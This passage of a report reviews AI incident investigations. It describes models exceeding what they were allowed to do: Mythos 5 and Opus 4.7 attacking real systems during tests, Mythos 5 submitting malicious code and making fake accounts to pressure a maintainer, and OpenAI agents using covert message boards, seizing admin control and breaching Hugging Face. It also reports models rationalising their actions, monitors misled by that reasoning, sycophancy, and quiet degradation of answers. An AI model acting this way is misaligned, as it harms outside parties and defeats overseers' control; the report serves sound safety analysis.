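- An internal research model lost contact with its target and attacked an unrelated company, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

The search missed a fourth incident, a January attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found it in a set that the AI agents doing the search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

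In the framework above, the open connection and the shared name were contextual factors. So was the lack of any statement in the prompts about which systems the models could attack. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed off as planned. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude's written reasoning had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation.

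In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now found two faults in the models, recklessness and "biased reasoning", which is a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. These sound like the character judgements that people avoid in blameless reviews, but they are more useful for a model because a lab can measure a tendency over many runs and then try to train it away.

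In one test behind the change of mind, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the original had received, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the original's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Some gap is reasonable, because the original had been given grounds to expect a simulation and the copies had not. The gap still shows that the model could recognise signs that the systems were real, and that something in the context was leading it to discount them.

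Anthropic then edited the replays to test what would have stopped each model. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real more often, with the share of replays rising from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. It gave up the original plan every time only when the latest output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

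Opus 4.7 needed a different correction. It had already written that its target was a real company, so adding proof of this barely changed how often it acted against the company (67% of replays, compared with 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero. This model was missing the fact that nobody had given it permission. An investigator who had read only the transcripts might have recommended giving both models clearer signs that the target was real, but this would not have helped either of them.

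Replays also cast doubt on a hopeful conclusion from July, when Anthropic pointed out that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run may have been lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. But the decisions may be linked, so a model that continues once may keep going. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

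The models' own earlier actions also influenced their behaviour. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted targets came right before its next turn, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw it in all three incidents it studied in depth.

### How sure can an investigator be of a difference?

Two rates can differ by chance, so an investigator has to work out how large a difference chance could produce with that sample size. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises, with no solution inside the permitted area, and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

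If the sample is 150 runs for each model, the standard error of a rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/150), which is 3.1 percentage points for Mythos 5 and 3.8 for Mythos 5.1. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(3.1² + 3.8²), or about 5 points. The observed gap is 49 points, with a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) of about 39 to 59 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

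The same calculation for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 gives a difference of 2 points, with an interval from about −9 to +13, so the results do not show which model is worse. Anthropic would need roughly 8,500 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points.

These intervals account only for chance. The AI system that ran the simulation was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so all three rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. Nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

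### Looking for the cause in training

To learn how the behaviour arose, and not only what would have stopped it, Anthropic scored models for biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, running each of 12 scenarios five times. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end, so its training was reducing the tendency. The score also fell between finished models, from about 4 for Mythos 5 to 1.6 for Mythos 5.1.

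A search of the training records found milder versions of the same behaviour. An AI classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest conduct by saying that a website was simulated, which was true in training. This often happened in faulty tasks that had no proper solution. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. Since the rates did not rise, training does not seem to have consistently rewarded the behaviour, but this does not explain where it came from.

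The most revealing evidence came from Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 before release. The first was trained partly on impossible tasks, where it earned a reward only by accepting that the task was impossible. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking the user unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

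After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from the middle of training and trained a new branch with a wider set of such exercises. The checkpoint had scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning, the released model scored 4.1, and the new branch scored 2.8. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The experiment suggests that the exercises help, but their absence cannot fully explain the problem, because the score was already high when the two branches split. Anthropic found no single root cause.

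Retraining can also show that a suspected cause can produce the behaviour. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. This makes training that rewards cheating a plausible cause of such attacks, but doesn't show that it caused the real one.

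### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an incident in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, but the attempt failed.

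The model had described the people involved as characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it believed this. On long tasks, software regularly replaces the earlier transcript with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information, some hinting and some stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some runs, they then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program made up the results of its actions. In others, they stopped the model and asked it about the target.

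If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting it should have made the attack less common. The rate did not change, and even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. Its answers did change. With about four edits, it was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test, but it still attacked when the team resumed the task.

The team also added a section telling the model not to attack. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 30%). The prohibition therefore prevented most attacks, whereas facts about the target had prevented none. Anthropic found something similar with Opus 4.7. An operator would normally put such a rule in the instructions, where it might work better than in a summary.

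The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 dropped its plan when told outright that a machine was real. The incidents were different, but where the text was placed may also explain part of the difference in results. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, where reminders work best, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work.

AISI compared Mythos 5 with six other models. Five of them, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question they were asked. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed that the project contained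 a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The team found no equally bad arguments for thinking that the maintainer was real, whereas random errors would have produced both kinds.

Replay figures are easy to misread as overall risks. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. In the original test, it had taken unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Both figures can be right because the replays began after the model had already taken most of the steps leading to the attack.

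### Why the evidence can mislead

A model's stated reasons can mislead the people and programs that read them. Anthropic tested an AI monitor, designed to review transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about half when Anthropic left only the actions and their results. The model's claim that everything was simulated had affected the monitor's results, much as it had influenced Anthropic's first account.

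Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that the operators would not read. Opus 4.7 usually said that it had permission to attack its target, but whenever it was asked who had given permission, it admitted that it had none.

Anthropic also looked beyond what the model wrote, using tools that translate a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. These tools sometimes produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

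When a model suspects that it is being tested, it can behave either worse or better in a replay than it would in real use. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every run with severe harm included reasoning, correctly, that the surroundings or at least the people in them were fake. Such a model might behave better if it knew that the stakes were real. Other models may behave well only because they suspect a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised simulations too often. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 said the same thing while it was attacking real systems.

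A replay also starts with the model's earlier misconduct in the transcript, which may make further misconduct more likely. If an investigator gives that transcript to a second model, the second model continues from actions it might never have taken itself. Usually, one AI makes up the replies from websites and tools and another grades the results, so an error by either can be mistaken for a finding about the model being tested.

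Careful record-keeping reduces some of these problems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the full message history and a copy of the files the agent was working on as the minimum for a replay. A lab that decides what to save only after an incident may have neither. Even a lab that has both cannot restore outside websites and services to their state at the time of the incident.

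## What have AI companies' reviews of their released products found?

A replay starts from a failure the lab already knows about, but with a released product the company first has to notice that something is wrong, which is often the slow part. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI explained five failures in their released products. The causes they gave range from ordinary software bugs to a reward that taught a model to talk about goblins.

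### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

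OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That post did not discuss the pre-release tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, described the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

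According to this second account, OpenAI develops many small changes separately and then combines them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer, and their weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

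An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user feedback has 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.85 to 0.72. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

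Several checks failed to stop the update. It got generally good results on OpenAI's standard question sets and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test before release measured sycophancy.

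The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to these vague impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test deserved less weight than it got because it was a poor check on the training with the new reward signal. That training had taught the model to give answers users liked, and the test largely measured whether users liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass.

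OpenAI did not say why it published a second account. It had published the first a day after the rollback began and later described it as initial details, so it probably knew more by May. Criticism may also have contributed. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, had called the first account "relatively thin", and he compared the second to a good outage post-mortem. OpenAI's explanation also changed, from blaming short-term feedback in April to saying in May that feedback was one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem.

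### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual feedback, and did not start investigating until late August. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

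The first bug appeared on 5 August, when some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

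The second bug came from a faulty setting that engineers introduced on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so the reply to a question in English might contain Thai characters.

The third bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. Claude's software draws each token (a word or part of a word) from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that the software sometimes discarded the most likely token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first, and engineers added a workaround. On 26 August they released code that dealt with the mismatch, and they removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed.

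But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. The fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running, which made it very hard to study. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method after finding that it was no longer as slow as it had been.

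Even these small percentages of requests can affect many people. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. If someone sent 45 messages, each with an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.992⁴⁵, or about 30%. In reality the chances were linked, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, later messages tended to go there too. As a result, some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

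An evaluation can miss a fault of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 80% of test questions right on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 points, so the test would not detect the drop. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. It added that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which helps to hide a fault from a test that scores only the final answer.

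Two further problems slowed the investigation. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not see the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

Anthropic undid the faulty setting on 2 September and released a routing fix on 4 September. It removed the third bug from one model that same day and from another on 12 September, after more complaints. It also removed the suspect code from Sonnet 4, although it had never reproduced the bug there. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, the day the post-mortem came out.

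### Grok's sixteen hours

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's statement, which the website *Groks instructies* reproduces, dates the start to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. Staff saw the replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

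xAI found no fault in the language model. It blamed old code that the update had brought back into use, which added a set of discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. To find out which instructions mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three it blamed. They told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore tended to join in.

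Ablation is a good method for this kind of question, but xAI did not publish the number of runs or the rate of offensive replies with and without each line. xAI also left another possible cause out of its statement. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The public line may have had no effect, or it may have made the old instructions more harmful. Testing Grok with the public line alone and with the old instructions alone would help to show which.

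xAI did not identify a failed check either. It described its usual tests, which include trying Grok's prompt against the kinds of people who use X, but did not say whether the 7 July update had gone through them.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code began in early March 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered them on 14 April, nine days before the company published its findings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product that affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that people therefore reported very different symptoms.

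The first change was to the default setting for how long the model in Claude Code thinks before it acts. At the "high" level, it sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. On 4 March Anthropic made "medium" the default. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, so on 7 April Anthropic restored the old one.

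The second was a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can see why it made each change to the code. On 26 March, Anthropic decided to save money by clearing the old reasoning once when someone returned after more than an hour. But the program cleared it at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored.

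This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and employees' own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find it and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

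The third change went out with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Opus 4.7 was wordy, so Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt limiting it to 25 words between actions and 100 in most final replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

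Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though not in the models themselves.

### Where the goblins came from

The mildest of the five failures has the most detailed explanation of its cause. After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI looked into complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the model use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the company did not find the cause until the pattern grew stronger in GPT-5.4 several months later.

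ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT, since (66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without words for creatures such as goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers containing those words.

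The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet goblins became more common without them as well, and by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because some of the model's own answers became examples for later training. It found many creature words in the training examples for GPT-5.5, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

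OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming agent. It published its explanation on 29 April 2026, after outsiders had noticed the instruction and Wired had written about it, according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

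The evidence that the reward signal contributed to the habit is good but incomplete. OpenAI showed that the signal favoured the words and that the words spread during training. It did not report retraining a model without the signal, which would have shown how much of the habit the signal caused.

### Did evaluations pass while users noticed harm?

In these cases, users seem to have found faults that the company's tests missed. The table shows how far this pattern holds. Where a company gave only the date of a repair, the third column shows the longest time it could have taken to find the fault.

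| Failure | Who noticed | Time to detection | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Some testers before release, then users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 3 days | Several training changes combined | Restored the earlier model |
| Claude's three bugs | Users | Up to 30 days for the first, 8 or 9 for the others | Routing, a faulty setting and a compiler bug | New routing, and undoing two changes |
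| Grok | xAI does not say who noticed first | Under a day | Old instructions in the prompt | Deleted them |
| Claude Code: less thinking | Users | Complaints began soon after; reversed after 34 days | A deliberate trade-off | Restored the old default |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Users | Up to 15 days | A bug | Corrected the code |
| Claude Code: word limits | Anthropic, in an investigation that users had prompted | Up to 4 days | An instruction in the prompt | Removed it |
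| Goblins | Users and employees | The month of the launch, but several months to find the cause | A reward signal | Changed the training, with a prompt instruction as a stopgap |

Claude's infrastructure bugs and the lost reasoning fit the pattern best. Users in the A/B test approved of GPT-4o, while some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts. The statement about Grok does not show that the update passed any test. Anthropic's evaluations detected the loss from the shorter thinking time, but managers underestimated how much customers would mind. Nobody was testing for goblins, and they did little harm.

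"The evaluations passed" can therefore describe different mistakes. OpenAI needed to write a test for sycophancy because it had none. Anthropic's tests in 2025 were too noisy and did not run continuously on the servers that customers used. Anthropic's prompt instruction passed a narrow set of tests but failed a wider one. More testing would have done little to prevent the mistake over thinking time, because the decision was wrong even though the measurement was sound.

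The pattern also partly reflects which failures become public. When an evaluation catches a fault before release, there is no public failure to review, so these cases cannot show how often evaluations work.

Users' complaints are unreliable evidence too. In September and October 2025 a growing number of people said Codex had got worse, although OpenAI's usage figures showed no such decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate for a week and made it easier to trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it. Staff were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

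OpenAI's review of complaints about Codex found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. Quality fell when Codex summarised a long conversation several times to save space, and this was happening in more sessions. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also running Codex in more complicated setups, with more tools connected. The complaints had some basis, but nothing OpenAI found could explain a steady decline.

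### Did the companies keep their promises?

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to block a launch over a model's bad behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

Results from the sycophancy tests are public. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 that August, quotes them. On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation for emotional reliance, one of the subjects OpenAI had researched but not included in its release process. OpenAI designed and ran all these tests itself.

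It is harder to tell whether the company now gives testers' doubts more weight. Before GPT-5.5 came out, employees noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI dealt with them by adding an instruction to Codex. That was a reasonable response to a harmless habit, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a harmful one. The temptation to rely on approval also remains. When OpenAI took GPT-4o off ChatGPT's menu in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations of models, recorded protests that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic by comparison.

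One of the promised repairs may have led to the goblins. In its first account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said it would let users choose between several default personalities. Training for that feature produced the reward signal that favoured goblins. Cook's warning that new defences create new places for flaws applies here, although OpenAI had other reasons to offer personalities.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. None of the three bugs is known to have come back. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately confirm that the servers running its models were healthy, so the new checks may have helped. But the faults that spring were in Claude Code, the program between the user and the model, where tests of the servers could not find them. As in 2025, three changes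 overlapped, and Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback.

This time Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on a broad set of evaluations, release risky changes gradually and have more employees use the public version. OpenAI had moved its staff to the public setup of Codex six months earlier, during its search for "ghosts".

Anthropic also wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models, but in June it apologised for doing so. Claude Fable 5 had been giving worse answers to some people who were trying to build competing AI models, or passing their requests to a weaker model, without telling them. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible. This was a policy rather than a bug, and it affected few customers,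 but it makes a general assurance in a post-mortem less convincing, particularly since users who suspect deliberate degradation have no way to check.

xAI has the weakest record. In February 2025 it blamed an employee for a change that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. In May it blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) lists what xAI then promised: published prompts, stricter reviews of changes and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok was posting praise of Hitler, and it stayed online for hours after staff had seen the replies. Publishing the prompts did help outsiders, who could see the change over the 4 July weekend. It could not warn them about instructions that old code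 was adding separately.

After the July incident, xAI said it had added monitoring and checks before release. Within days it had to correct two more faults (Willison, 2025). When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, so publicity about the first failure had helped cause another. When asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt to address both faults.

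OpenAI turned its temporary Codex group into a permanent team. When users complained in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex, the team's leader acknowledged the reports on 15 May and said the next day that the team had fixed two faults that could explain them, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. That was much faster than the search the previous autumn, though these faults may have been easier to find.

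## How was the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident investigated?

Users revealed most of the failures in released products. An internal test has no users, so the company running it may be the only one able to see it go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, and OpenAI took another week to realise that the intruders were its own agents.

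Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI and the other by three outside researchers. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. Both reports cover what the agents did in detail, but contain much less about why people at OpenAI kept the tests running after the first warnings.

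### What people knew, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the evaluation without some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied instead on keeping the agents isolated. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

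The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | What people did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said whom the team told |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated a security alert and advised that the evaluation need not stop | They had traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using a shared internal service as a message board |
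| 5–6 July | After that service failed, responders took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it | Agents had gained administrator control of it. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board or why it mattered |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations | The security team had closed the one route it knew about |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | AI agents had carried it out |
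| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | OpenAI did not suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | A new alert led responders to start shutting the evaluation down | Agents had compromised OpenAI's internal systems. Nobody had yet linked this to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in its investigation and reported them | Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident |
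| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |

Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. Only one team at the company knew this. The staff on call on 27 June had found the message board in their own investigation, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage had not heard of it, even though the agents were using the failed service to exchange messages.

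Like many investigations, the response of 5 July stopped at a fault that someone knew how to fix. Responders found the flaw that had given the agents administrator control, blocked it and told the software's maker. OpenAI acknowledges in a summary published with the report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. The agents had a new message board the day after the evaluations restarted.

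Outcome bias makes it easy to judge the on-call staff too harshly for their advice of 27 June, which looks like the worst mistake in hindsight. An evaluation of hacking skills produces traffic that looks like hacking, so they may have taken the alert for an ordinary side effect, though OpenAI does not give their reasons. Stopping that run would not have prevented the intrusion by itself, because the agents that entered Hugging Face came from evaluations that OpenAI launched from 7 July onwards. The decision to restart therefore deserves at least as much attention as the advice.

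The sighting in late May was perhaps the most important. OpenAI trained the main research model while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet in ways the company had not intended. If the team's observation had led someone to close those channels in May, the model might have had less chance to learn to use them.

OpenAI was also lucky to find out when it did. The alert of 19 July went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would probably have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records.

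### OpenAI's report

OpenAI's account covers the technical events, the lessons for security and alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend), and its planned changes. The main security lesson is that OpenAI had relied too heavily on individual controls. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that had one, so the restriction was much weaker than it looked.

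On alignment, OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, a model that rarely gave up, and messages from other agents that drew it away from its goal. The evidence that impossible tasks contributed is good. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved ((93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47). Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Hard tasks probably kept agents working longer, so these figures cannot show how much each factor contributed.

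OpenAI also searched the model's training records for similar behaviour. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the model's training runs. The rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The model earned a reward in some of these episodes, so training may have strengthened this behaviour. OpenAI did not report repeating any of the training without those rewards, which would have tested this more directly.

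OpenAI makes two claims about what better safeguards would have done. It says that, in an evaluation it built after the incident, using the instructions and software of its public products could cut models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. No such monitor was running on the evaluations that led to the breach.

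The claim about monitoring deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitors for the retrospective reviews to better detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Any monitor that benefited from that work should do well on the same events. An earlier alert would also not have been enough on its own, since a security tool alerted people on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

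The planned changes to how staff respond may therefore matter as much as the new monitors. OpenAI promises rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents gained control of the machine running one of OpenAI's services and read hundreds of stored secrets.

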